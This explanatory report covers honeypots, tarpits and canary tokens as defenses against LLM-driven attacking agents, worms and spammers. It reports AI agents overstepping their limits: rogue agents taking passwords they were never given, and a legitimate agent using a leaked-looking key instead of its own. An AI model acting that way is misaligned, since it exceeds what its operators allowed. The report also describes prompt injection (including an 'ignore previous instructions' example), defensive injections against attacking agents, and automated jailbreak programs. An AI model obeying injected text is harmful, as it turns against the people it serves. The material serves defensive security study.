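# Honeypots and tarpits as defenses against autonomous malicious agents

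## What honeypots, tarpits and canaries are, and what they are meant to catch

Honeypots, tarpits and canaries are traps that defenders set for the people and programs that attack their computers. A honeypot is a fake system or service with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect. A tarpit is a service that answers very slowly or without end, to use up an attacker's time or money. A canary, or honeytoken, is a fake credential, file or record that raises an alert when someone uses it. A decoy is any fake asset that a defender plants to mislead an attacker, including honeypots and canaries.

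Honeypots go back at least to the 1980s, as Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field. For most of that time, the attackers were either people or simple programs such as worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. Some attackers now use software driven by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. This software reads a server's responses and works out what to try next, which raises the question of whether traps built for people and simple programs also work on it.

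Traps may work less well against LLM agents than against earlier attackers. Honeypots have traditionally relied on realism and obscurity, but an LLM can weigh many small clues together and act on a suspicion, according to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026). But traps might instead work better than before, because LLM agents take in whatever text a trap gives them.

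### The traps

Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defined a honeypot as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use," and sorted honeypots by how much they let an attacker do. Low-interaction honeypots only imitate a system. Honeyd, an early open-source example, monitors unused internet addresses and answers connection attempts as though a machine were there. Its answers follow a script, so a command outside the script usually gets an error message. This makes such a honeypot easy to run and fairly safe, but also easier to recognize. A high-interaction honeypot is a real machine running real software. Spitzner's example is the honeynet, a network of real computers behind a gateway that lets attackers in and restricts what they can send out. It records much more, but it takes more work to run, and an intruder may use it against somebody else.

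One honeypot, a fake water treatment plant that the security company Forescout exposed to the internet, caught a pro-Russian hacktivist group named TwoNet in September 2025. The group logged in to the plant's control panel and, over a little more than a day, defaced the login page, cut the panel off from the controllers that fed it data, changed the controllers' settings, and switched off logs and alarms. It then announced on Telegram that it had attacked a real utility.

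Chris Wellons built a tarpit for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH lets a server send any number of lines of text before it identifies itself. *Endlessh* (Wellons, 2019) describes a program that sends one line of random characters every ten seconds and never identifies itself. This can hold a client for days, unless the client has a firm time limit, in which case it disconnects and moves on. During a spike that lasted about 20 hours, Wellons had 1,378 clients stuck at the same time, and the program needed only 78 bytes of its own memory to keep track of each. The boundary between tarpits and honeypots is loose, and Spitzner classifies LaBrea, a tarpit for worms, as a "sticky" honeypot.

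Canaries need no machine. An early account published by Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No such patient exists, so staff have no reason to open the record, and an employee who does is probably snooping. Modern canaries are often fake keys to cloud services. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how an intruder stole a batch of the software company's secrets in April 2025 through a vulnerable automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub. The batch included canary keys. When the intruder ran a tool to check whether the stolen keys worked, the tool tried a canary and triggered an alert that showed the company where the intruder had come in. The company says its staff contained the intrusion within minutes.

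Alerts can be slower than that. *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, the instructions for Canarytokens' fake Amazon keys, gives a delay of 2 to 30 minutes because the alert first passes through Amazon's own logs. Half an hour was perhaps tolerable against a person working through a network by hand, but it is a larger share of the time defenders have against ARTEX, an open-source AI attack framework. Todd reports in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that some intrusions using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

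### The premise behind all of them

All of these traps depend on the assumption that legitimate users have no reason to touch a fake asset. Most security monitoring has to pick an attacker out of a mass of ordinary activity, and much of what it flags is harmless. A honeypot has no ordinary activity, so it raises far fewer alerts. Spitzner gave the example of ten a day where conventional tools raise 10,000.

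In practice the assumption holds fairly well, with exceptions. Symantec's article acknowledged that the person who opened a fake file might be a confused employee. A few Grafana Labs employees set off canaries while exploring, before the company had announced them. The company also advises restraint in planting canaries in public code, where automated scanners find them. These incidents are nuisances that a short conversation usually settles.

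AI systems working for legitimate users may be a bigger exception. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran several attacking agents and one legitimate agent on a test service that offered a canary key as bait. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the page with the bait anyway, used the key that looked leaked instead of its own, and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model, and in another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. The result therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often. Ghifiardi advises treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways that a defender can undo, such as a 15-minute block.

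### How an LLM agent takes a step

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in a loop through tools, reading each result before choosing its next step. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and limits. Its context is the text the model can read at a given step, including the results of its earlier actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent for attacking computers can run on the same loop.

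Suppose someone has told an agent to break into a network. The harness combines the instructions, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps into one long text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The context is converted into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces more tokens, which form either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to connect to a particular address. The model cannot make the connection itself, so the harness makes it, adds the reply to the end of the context, and sends the whole context to the model again. If the reply came from a honeypot, the honeypot's text is now in the context, and the model will process it at this step and at later ones.

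Whoever runs the agent must either pay a company that hosts the model to process all these tokens or process them on their own machines. Since Codex submits the entire history at each step, the amount of data it sends grows with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin acknowledges. But the provider can store its work on the unchanged part of the text and reuse it, and when this caching succeeds, computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The context window limits how much text a model can handle at once, so when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

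Wasting an agent's time is different from running up its token bill. A long page of plausible text uses tokens when the model first reads it and adds some cost to later steps. A tarpit like Endlessh sends very little data, and the model is idle while the harness waits, so the token bill hardly rises. The harness may not wait long either. Codex's tool for running commands, for example, accepts a time limit for each command.

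### Worms, people and agents

A worm has no such loop. It runs the same fixed code at each address it finds, so if its author did not foresee a tarpit, it will get stuck in the same tarpit every time. It also cannot be persuaded by the text it receives, because it does not interpret what the text means.

People do read, and they get tired, bored and nervous, and their nervousness helps defenders. In the Tularosa study, an experiment with 130 professional red-teamers (people who attack an organization's systems at its request), researchers told some participants that deception might be present. According to *Rouxii* (2026), this warning alone was enough to make attackers progress less and expend more effort, even when they could not reliably tell which systems were fake. Even so, 90% of organizations in a British government pilot preferred not to advertise their traps, according to Infosecurity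 Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

An LLM agent, like a person, can read a fake file and notice that something is off. It does not tire, though, and usually stops only because of a limit on steps, tokens or time in its harness. Its suspicion is also easier for the operator to adjust. A person has to learn from experience or from colleagues what a honeypot looks like, whereas an operator can add a warning to the instructions of a thousand copies of an agent at once. Xie and colleagues treat suspicion as a decision about resources, in which the agent can keep attacking a doubtful host or skip to the next one. That decision need not involve anything like the unease of the Tularosa participants, so results from human attackers cannot be assumed to apply to agents.

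Bridges and colleagues place LLM agents between scripted bots and human attackers, and argue that agents are the right target for a newer kind of honeypot in which an LLM writes the fake system's replies. Such a honeypot is needlessly expensive against bots, and a skilled human will see through it, but an agent might stay for a long time and run up a bill. This was a forecast, and they complained of a "data desert" because most real traffic to honeypots came from crude bots.

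### Prompt injection

Only LLM agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model follows the hidden instruction.

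Older software has had a similar problem with machines executing data as commands, and programmers largely fixed it by keeping data and commands separate. David C doubts that the same fix would work for LLMs. An LLM processes instructions and data together as one series of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Training can make it less likely to obey a stray instruction but can't rule that out.

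Prompt injection is usually an attacker's technique, but a honeypot can use it for defense because the attacker's agent has to read what the honeypot sends. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the idea to late 2024, when two groups independently put injections into honeypots. Reworr and Volkov used them to make an attacking agent reveal itself, and Pasquini and colleagues used them to make it sabotage its own attack.

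It is uncertain how long injection will keep working as a defense, because developers train models to resist it to protect their ordinary customers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI included automatically generated injection attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents doing ordinary work, an LLM judge rated an average of 19.6% of attack runs successful. The rate was 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a rate for office tasks is weak evidence about an agent whose operator expects hostile text. Canaries and plain honeypots have the advantage of not needing injection.

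### Three kinds of malicious agent

Most of the research has been on intruding agents, which break into computers. These agents are in use. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) relays an FBI notice of ARTEX campaigns against organizations from manufacturers to law firms. The premise that only attackers touch a decoy fits intruding agents well, because they have no legitimate reason to be anywhere on the network they attack.

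Scamming agents defraud people by email, telephone or chat, so a fake server is of little use against them. The equivalent of a honeypot is a fake victim. Bridges and colleagues mention chatbots that researchers have built to keep email and phone scammers talking. The first message or call alone may not show that the sender or caller is a fraud, because strangers do write to wrong addresses and call wrong numbers.

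Rogue agents are AI agents that take harmful actions their developer or operator did not authorize. For example, an agent assigned to work on a company's code might take passwords it was never given. Like a dishonest employee, it already has permission to be inside the company's systems. Symantec's article described catching insiders as the main use for honeytokens, since insiders know where the valuable files are and can reach them. But decoys for rogue agents are hard to place, because an agent may come across them while doing its authorized work. Ghifiardi counts the legitimate agent that used the canary key as a false alarm, though an operator who had told the agent to use only its own key might reasonably have called it a minor case of rogue behavior.

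### Four things a trap can do

A trap can detect an attacker, delay it, divert it from a real target, or gather information about its methods. Writers often fail to distinguish these purposes, and vendors' language adds to the confusion. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the British pilot, which involved 121 organizations, found that terminology was inconsistent.

A decoy that succeeds at one purpose, such as detecting intruders, may not succeed at others, such as delaying, studying or diverting them. Grafana Labs' canary detected an intruder but did not itself slow the intruder down. Endlessh delays its clients but reveals little about them, because they never get as far as trying a password. Forescout's decoy water plant yielded a detailed record of TwoNet's methods, but it is unclear whether it diverted the group from a real plant, because nobody knows what TwoNet would otherwise have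 done that day.

Diversion is the hardest of the four to establish, since an attack that fails to reach the real system may have failed for other reasons. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for a defense that sends suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application. If the deception only made the attack harder, there would be fewer successful break-ins on both the original and the copy. If it diverted the attacker, break-ins would succeed on the copy while the original stayed intact.

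A similar comparison is needed before crediting a trap with preventing theft. Ghifiardi ran 60 sessions in which an agent tried to export records from a test service whose debugging page leaked the key. In 20 sessions the leak stayed in place, and the agent got the records every time. In another 20 Ghifiardi hardened the service by removing the page. Hardening means removing a real weakness rather than adding a fake one. The agent never got the records in these sessions. In the last 20 the page gave out a canary key, and the service cut off any client that used it. The agent again got no records, and the canary exposed it in 19 sessions. The canary therefore added detection but no measurable prevention beyond hardening. Without the hardening-only sessions, the canary would have appeared to cause the drop from 20 thefts to none. The model was small and the task told it where to look, so the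 figures may not carry over to stronger attackers.

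## What simple models predict about cost and delay

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much time, money and risk a trap can impose on an attacker. The three calculations here use figures invented for illustration, and each depends heavily on one assumption about the attacker.

### Delay

Suppose an attacker scans a list of addresses one at a time. A share q of them are tarpits that hold a connection for T seconds, and every other address takes t seconds. The mean time per address is

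(1 − q)t + qT.

If 1% of the addresses are tarpits that each hold the scanner for 600 seconds, and every other address takes 1 second, the mean time per address is 6.99 seconds, so the scan takes about seven times as long as it would without tarpits. This assumes that the scanner never disconnects first. If it disconnects after 5 seconds, the mean falls to 1.04 seconds, a slowdown of only 4%. To double this scanner's total time, the defender would have to turn a quarter of the addresses into tarpits.

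A scanner can also open many connections at once. With 1,000 open, the seven-second mean works out to seven milliseconds per address, and the attacker can offset the delay by opening more.

A defender can get around time limits by keeping each delay short. The defense in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* delays each deceptive answer by 2 to 4 seconds, which few programs would treat as a failure. These delays add up because they apply to every deceptive answer, not to one address in a hundred. An agent that received 100 such answers in sequence would lose about five of the 25 minutes that agents facing deception had in most of the paper's trials. That loss would matter much less to an agent that runs unattended all night, unless the defender used the time to respond to an alert.

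### Token cost

Suppose each step of an LLM agent adds a tokens to its transcript, and the model rereads the whole transcript at every step. In n steps it reads

a + 2a + ... + na = a·n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If a is 1,000, an agent reads 210,000 tokens over 20 steps and 5.05 million over 100 steps, about 24 times as many tokens for five times as many steps. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the bill rises from 21 cents to about $5. On these figures, keeping an agent busy with a decoy for a long time looks like a good way to increase the bill for the agent's operator.

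This calculation holds only if the operator pays full price for every rereading. If the provider caches the history and charges a tenth of the usual price for tokens it has already processed, the 100-step run costs about 60 cents. The operator can also cut costs by having the harness replace the history with a short summary every 20 steps. The long run then becomes five short ones, which read 1.05 million tokens in total, plus the summaries.

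The operator can also limit losses by setting a total token budget. The attack policy of Xie and colleagues does this and also lowers a target's priority as the agent uses tokens on it, so a decoy that uses up many tokens makes the agent more likely to leave. The attack still ends if the agent uses its last tokens inside a decoy.

Defenders who use LLMs also have to pay for them. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planning the decoys cost a median of $2.0 to $2.4 per application, depending on the configuration, and an optional LLM that added decoys during the attack cost another $1.8 to $1.9 per run. Either amount is more than the 60 cents in the example with caching. A defender who wants to spend less than the attacker therefore has good reason to use fixed text, which costs almost nothing to send.

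### Deterrence

Decoys might also discourage attackers from trying at all. Suppose that breaking into a real system brings a prize V and that any attempt costs c. An attacker who hits a decoy gets no prize and also loses L, perhaps because the defender blocks its address or learns its methods. If a share p of the targets are decoys and the attacker cannot tell which, the expected gain from attacking one target at random is

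(1 − p)V − pL − c.

Attacking is profitable on average as long as p, the probability that a target is a decoy, is below (V − c)/(V + L), where V is the value of compromising a real system, c is the cost of an attempt and L is the additional loss from attacking a decoy. With V = $1,000, c = $5 and L = $50, the limit is about 95%, so the defender would need about 18 decoys for every real system to make attacking unprofitable. Decoys alone will seldom deter an attacker whose attempts are this cheap.

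This result depends mainly on L, the attacker's loss. L would have to be $990, almost as much as the prize, to bring the limit down to 50%. A person who risks prison may well face a loss that large, but someone running an LLM agent from a rented server might lose only the server.

A smaller prize also lowers the limit, to 21% if V is only $20. A tarpit or token drain that raised the cost of an attempt from $5 to $10 would then lower it to 14%. The same increase would hardly affect the attacker with the $1,000 prize. Decoys may therefore deter attackers with thin margins. These perhaps include some mass scammers, since most people who receive a scam message never pay.

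Detection needs far fewer decoys. If 10% of the machines on a network are decoys, an intruder who tries ten machines at random has about a 65% chance of touching at least one.

### A signaling game

The deterrence calculation leaves out the defender's choice of how each system looks. *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) includes this choice in a signaling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message that may be false. Each system is randomly assigned to be normal or a honeypot, in fixed proportions. The defender knows which it is and can present it truthfully or disguise it as the other type. The attacker sees only this presentation and decides whether to attack, withdraw, or test the system first. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) explains that testing always uses some of the attacker's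 resources but reduces the loss if the system is a honeypot.

Carroll and Grosu looked for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which neither player can gain by unilaterally changing strategy and the attacker's beliefs follow from the defender's strategy by the rules of probability.

Pawlick and Zhu solved a version without the test. They found no equilibrium in which the presentation reveals what each system is, because the attacker would then attack only the normal systems, and the defender would do better by swapping the labels. In the equilibria they found, the defender presents every system the same way, and the attacker ignores the presentation and decides based on the proportion of honeypots. In their example, the attacker gains 15 from attacking a normal system and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot, so the attacker gains on average from attacking until honeypots make up about 40% of the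 network. The deterrence calculation uses the same inequality, but the limit is lower here because the loss is much larger relative to the gain.

The defender's payoff jumps at this limit. Pawlick and Zhu give the defender 1 for each normal system that survives, −10 for each one that falls, and 5 for each attack on a honeypot. When 40% of the systems are honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the defender averages −4 per system, but at 41% the attacker withdraws and the average rises to about 0.6. An attacker near the limit gives up almost nothing by attacking anyway, so Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious one might accept a small loss to do a lot of damage.

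They then gave the attacker an imperfect detector, which flags 80% of falsely presented systems and wrongly flags 50% of truthfully presented ones. On a network with 50% honeypots, the detector lowers the defender's payoff from 0.5 to about −2, because the attacker no longer withdraws from every system. When honeypots make up between 30% and 40% of the network, however, the defender gains from the detector, because an attacker who would otherwise attack every system leaves some alone, including some real ones. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, derived the equilibria more generally and again found that a deceiver sometimes benefits when the other side has an accurate detector.

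LLM agents may have much better detectors than this. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the Rouxii attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19% without them. Suppose a detector caught 97% of honeypots and never flagged a real system. With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, honeypots disguised as normal systems would have to make up about 96% of the network to deter the attacker, up from 40%.

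A defender can try to cause false alarms by making real systems look like honeypots, the other disguise in Carroll and Grosu's game. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* argues that this should work on most attackers because honeypots are rare and hard to subvert completely, so an attacker who finds one should usually do better elsewhere. A few may stay for the challenge or for revenge.

In practice, a working server cannot change its appearance freely because it has a job to do. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes how often normal machines look busy and lets the defender choose only how the honeypots look. When honeypots are scarce, the attacker attacks everything. As their share rises, the attacker first spares some of the busy-looking machines, and later spares all the quiet ones and most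 or some of the busy ones. The attacks never stop entirely, because if they did, the defender would have no reason to spend resources making honeypots look busy. Every busy-looking machine would then be real, and attacking would be worthwhile again.

Other models address where to place honeypots, which *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* treats as a limited resource. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) describes a game in which the attacker picks a route through a network, weighing the reward against the risk of capture, while the defender places honeypots along the possible routes. In equilibrium, the defender randomizes the placement, because an attacker could avoid honeypots in fixed positions.

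Signaling games like Pawlick and Zhu's assume that the attacker knows the proportion of honeypots and responds to it optimally, but real attackers rarely know it. An LLM agent might also attack a system it suspects is a honeypot just because it was instructed to keep going, in which case the deterrence limit would be of little use in predicting its behavior.

### Misdirecting an automated judge

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) models a contest in which the attacker relies on software to recognize success. Its main example is jailbreaking, or finding prompts that get an AI model to produce output its developer prohibits. The defender has a model to protect and a detector for harmful responses. The attacker has a program that writes prompts, an automated judge that scores the responses, and enough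 time to verify K of the results properly, often by hand.

In each round the attacker sends N prompts. When the detector catches a harmful response, the defender either blocks it with a refusal or replaces it with a harmless fake that looks like a success. The judge then picks the responses that look successful, the attacker verifies up to K of them, and the program uses the scores to write better prompts.

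Blocking fails in the long run if the detector ever misses. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt works unless the detector catches the response. The judge's task is simple because refusals are easy to recognize. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector misses 5% of harmful responses and the judge recognizes 90% of those that get through. Each prompt then has a 4.5% chance of producing a success that the attacker notices. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.045)^N, which is 99% for 100 prompts.

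Suppose the defender answers detected prompts with fakes and the judge accepts 70% of them. Out of 1,000 prompts, 50 get past the detector, and the judge recognizes 45 of these as successes. The other 950 receive fakes, and the judge accepts 665. Only 45 of the 710 apparent successes, or 6.3%, are real. If g is this share and the attacker can check K apparent successes per round, its chance of verifying a real one in a round is at most 1 − (1 − g)^K, however many prompts it sends. This limit is 6.3% with one check, 48% with ten, and above 99% with 100, so misdirection protects the defender only while the attacker can check just a few apparent successes.

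The model holds the error rates fixed, but an attacker who expected fakes could adjust the judge, so this limit is not an equilibrium. Soosahabi and Namsani reply that a stricter judge would also reject more real successes, and that checking more results by hand instead would give up much of the advantage of automation.

Soosahabi and Namsani's fake responses combine a friendly opening, a coherent but useless passage built from the shuffled words of the prompt, and a follow-up question. These fooled six automated judges between 43% and 98% of the time on average. Soosahabi and Namsani then ran three attack programs on 50 harmful requests each, against two small models. The table gives the number of requests on which each program actually succeeded.

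| Attack program | First model, blocking | First model, misdirection | Second model, blocking | Second model, misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| PAIR | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

GPTFuzz stopped after 6 or 7 attempts on average under misdirection, compared with 34 to 38 under blocking, because its judge misclassified a fake answer as a success. An attacker who kept going after the first apparent success might have done better. The models were also old or small, and GPTFuzz used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write its prompts, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest attackers of late 2026. Misdirection also gives innocent users whom the detector flags by mistake a misleading answer instead of a clear refusal. Soosahabi and Namsani did not measure this drawback.

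The model explicitly excludes cases in which the attacker can check every attempt directly and with little effort. An intruding agent can often do this, for example by trying a stolen key on the system it is meant to open. The analysis applies better to stolen data that is hard to check, such as a file of customer records that may be fake. Scammers can reliably check whether the money arrives, but by then they may have spent hours on a fake victim.

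## Deployed traps against worms, spammers and web crawlers

How long a tarpit delays an attacker depends mostly on how long the attacker's software waits before disconnecting. Defenders have recorded this wait on the internet since 2001, first for worms, then for spam programs, and most recently for web crawlers, which collect pages automatically. Over that time, some of the software's developers learned to avoid the traps.

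### Worms

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected an estimated 359,000 machines in 14 hours. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses and attacked the web servers it found there. Tom Liston saw the worm constantly probing his network, where only 20 to 30% of the addresses were in use. In *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, he recalls that most of the ways he thought of to stop the worm were illegal, so he decided to slow it down instead. The resulting program, LaBrea, works in four steps.

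1. When a packet arrives for an address on the local network, the router broadcasts a request for the machine that holds the address. LaBrea watches these requests. If several in a row get no reply over a few seconds, it treats the address as unused.
2. LaBrea then replies to the router with a made-up hardware address. The router sends the packets there, and LaBrea reads them.
3. A connection over TCP, the protocol that web servers use, opens with three packets: a request, an acceptance and a confirmation. LaBrea sends the acceptance, and the worm's machine confirms. The worm now has what looks like a working connection to a web server.
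4. LaBrea ignores whatever comes next. The worm's machine sends data, receives no acknowledgment, and keeps trying until its operating system gives up.

Each side of a TCP connection also announces a window, the number of bytes it is ready to receive. The first version of LaBrea announced a window of 10 bytes, which kept traffic on the defender's network low. A later "persist" mode cut the window to zero. The sender then has to hold its data and check periodically whether there is room. As long as LaBrea keeps replying that there is none, the connection can stay open indefinitely.

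Liston's announcement of the first version, which Leonard (2001) forwarded in *LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, included results from an old Pentium computer without a hard disk that covered 50 unused addresses. In ten minutes it received 54 connections and held them for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds, or about an hour and a half in total. Code Red ran on Windows NT, which timed out connections fairly soon, but a scanner running on Linux stayed connected for 24 minutes and sent only 170 bytes.

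Liston's figure of an hour and a half wasted in ten minutes shows that a worm could get stuck, but not that Code Red spread any more slowly. Code Red ran about 100 scanning threads on each machine, and a held connection stopped only one of them. The worm also chose from about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so it rarely hit one of Liston's 50. By the delay formula, those 50 addresses added about a millionth of a second to the average probe. To add a whole second, defenders would have needed tarpits on roughly 43 million addresses.

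In *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (2004), Niels Provos describes Honeyd, his program that lets one computer pose as thousands on unused addresses. Honeyd copies the quirks of each operating system's network software from the database of Nmap, a common scanning tool, so that an Nmap scan reports the system Honeyd is imitating. A 1.1 GHz Pentium III running Honeyd could handle more than 2,000 TCP exchanges per second. Covering more addresses raises the chance of catching a randomly scanning worm early, so it helps that Honeyd needs little hardware to cover many.

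Provos simulated what would happen if each honeypot immunized any infected machine that contacted it. The simulation used a standard model of epidemics, in which s, i and r are the shares of machines that are susceptible, infected and immunized:

ds/dt = −βis

di/dt = βis − γi

dr/dt = γi

β is the rate at which an infected machine finds vulnerable ones, and γ is the rate at which it contacts honeypots. Provos took the parameters from a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, 150 of them infected at the start, and 50 probes per second from each infected machine. Immunization took one second after contact. The honeypots numbered zero, 4,000, 65,000 or 262,000 and started working either 20 minutes or an hour after the worm's release.

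Starting the honeypots after an hour was too late, because the worm had already reached every vulnerable machine. When they started after 20 minutes, 262,000 honeypots kept the worm from reaching all the machines. An infected machine that sends 50 probes per second across 4.3 billion addresses finds a vulnerable one about every four minutes at first, so the infection doubles in under three minutes. After 20 minutes the worm has infected about 22,000 machines, or 6% of the vulnerable ones. From then on, an infected machine meets one of the 262,000 honeypots after five and a half minutes on average, compared with almost six hours if there were only 4,000.

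The result therefore depends on a fast reaction, a very large block of unused addresses, and working immunization code that is ready before the worm appears. Using that code would be hack-back, since the defender would be changing software on someone else's computer. Provos thought that scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and patching them remotely was probably unfeasible for ethical reasons, but that immunizing a machine that had contacted a honeypot might be appropriate. Laurent Oudot had already put the idea into practice against the Blaster worm in 2003.

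A less intrusive use of honeypots is to record a worm's attack so that it can be blocked elsewhere. Many of a random scanner's connection attempts go unanswered, so a passive monitor never records the attack, whereas a honeypot accepts the connection and receives the worm's code. Provos proposed placing Honeyd in front of a few high-interaction honeypots to filter out familiar traffic. If one of these honeypots was compromised, software could derive a signature (a pattern that identifies the attack), and the network's border equipment could block matching traffic. The signatures would come from a program by Christian Kreibich and Jon Crowcroft that looked for strings of bytes that recurred across connections to a honeypot. This works well against worms because they send much the same bytes to every victim. An LLM agent can write different commands each time, so a signature taken from one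 attack may not match the next.

### Spam

Spammers depend on volume, so a slow mail server can in principle hurt them more than it hurts ordinary senders. The free operating system OpenBSD included a mail tarpit called spamd from version 3.3. *Assembling the parts* (2013) explains that spamd worked from a list of addresses that had recently sent spam. The firewall redirected connections from those addresses to spamd, which answered at one byte per second. It then refused the message, by default with a temporary error code, according to OpenBSD's *spamd* manual.

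Spammers could get around this by opening more connections. In April 2003, a member of a mailing list suggested that many tarpits together might slow down the big spammers. Welty (2003) replied that the idea was some years old and had worked better against earlier spam software, which could not do several things at once. Tobias Eggendorfer made the same point in Linux Magazine in 2007. A bulk mailer can open connections from more than 64,000 ports, and a tarpit ties up one connection. To tie up a quarter of these connections, defenders would have to turn a quarter of the world's mail servers into tarpits, or over six million by Eggendorfer's estimate of 25 million in total.

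The other way to get around a tarpit is to disconnect early. Slides from OpenBSD give the disconnection times of about 110,000 connections from blacklisted senders over 36 hours. Many connections lasted around 400 seconds, the time needed to complete the whole exchange at one byte per second, and the longest lasted more than an hour. But there were smaller peaks at 60 and 30 seconds, and many senders disconnected after only a few seconds, which had been less common in the first year or so.

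Bob Beck, spamd's main author, used spammers' impatience to filter them out. The new version replied slowly to every unknown sender for the first ten seconds and then at normal speed, a delay that genuine mail servers tolerate. Senders that stayed connected then met greylisting, in which spamd temporarily refuses a first message and accepts the sender only if it tries again later, as real mail servers do.

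In one hour at the University of Alberta, *Greylisting stats* (Beck, 2005) reports, the main mail server received 7,500 connections from senders it already trusted. Another 14,500 connections ended before the ten seconds were up, 13,500 of them at about the three-second mark. About 4,500 lasted long enough to receive the temporary refusal. The tarpit had almost stopped working as a punishment, since most of the senders who left early lost only about three seconds, but it kept their mail out and used very few resources. Beck did not check that everyone who left was a spammer, and describes himself as a bit biased. The spammers could still try elsewhere, and OpenBSD counted it as a success that they would "go away and bother someone else".

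In the same hour, spamd tarpitted 1,800 connections from machines that had written to a spamtrap, an email address that nobody uses for real mail and that works much like a canary. By default, a new sender that writes to one is blacklisted for 24 hours. The method works however long the sender is prepared to wait, and defenders can share the results. From 2006, the university's spamtraps supplied a blocklist that anyone could download. Provos had similarly used Honeyd to imitate badly configured servers that would forward anyone's mail. These collected more than six million spam messages from over 1,500 addresses and passed them to a shared spam filter.

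A tarpit on a working mail server must also avoid delaying customers. *Distributed Tarpitting* (Hunter, Terry and Judge, 2003) describes a system at eircom.net, an Irish internet provider with about 500,000 customers. With the paper's example settings, a sender could write to 1,000 recipients without delay. After that, the server waited one second before accepting each further recipient, and added another second for every 100 more. The provider's mail servers shared their counts, so a sender could not reset its count by switching servers. The counts fell over time so ordinary senders would not build up a delay.

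Before the tarpit, bursts of incoming mail drove deliveries to five or ten times the normal rate. In the months after the provider lowered the thresholds to realistic values in early 2003, the bursts that still occurred reached two or three times the normal rate. The tarpit may not have caused this drop, because spam came in irregular waves and there was no similar mail system without a tarpit for comparison.

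One sender delivered more than 40,000 messages in the first two hours, averaging about seven per second, even though the tarpit took effect after 15 minutes. It then dropped to about 20 per minute for three hours. Later it settled at around two per second, just slow enough to avoid the delay for most of the next four and a half hours. Hunter and colleagues believed that the spammer had noticed the tarpit and was working around it. The tarpit still slowed the sender, but the slower pace also kept the staff from noticing the spam.

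Parallel connections were also a problem here. In a simulation with 100 connections opened at once, each could deliver its first 1,000 messages before the shared count caught up, so 100,000 messages arrived without delay. The tarpit then slowed the spammer to about 3.4 messages per second. Delivering almost 400,000 messages in total took a day, compared with less than an hour without the tarpit.

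Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, weaken any defense that counts messages by address. A thousand machines that each send 900 messages would deliver 900,000 without any of them reaching eircom's example threshold. Blocklists also have to list each machine separately. Delay can still deter a botnet if its software disconnects from slow connections. Simpson, in *Spammers continue to suffer from “premature disconnection”*, plotted how soon different spam bots disconnected when a large customer slowed their traffic, and argued that spammers need to deliver tens of millions of messages on time to make a profit. Simpson was writing for MailChannels, which had a commercial interest in the method, and the customer slowed only machines that were already on a blocklist.

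### Web crawlers

Site owners were trapping crawlers long before AI companies began collecting text. Spammers used crawlers to gather email addresses from web pages, and some sites responded with automatically generated pages that linked only to more such pages. Eggendorfer sampled 23,000 web pages and found an average of 6.4 new links on each, compared with about 20 on a typical tarpit page. The extra links gradually filled the crawler's list of pages to visit, and in trials the trap held these crawlers for days. A crawler could escape by limiting its time on each site, but it would then miss some of the real addresses there.

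The mazes of 2025 and 2026 mainly target crawlers that collect text for training LLMs. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, but nothing forces them to comply. The developer of the best-known maze, Nepenthes, began work after Facebook's crawler hit his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*.

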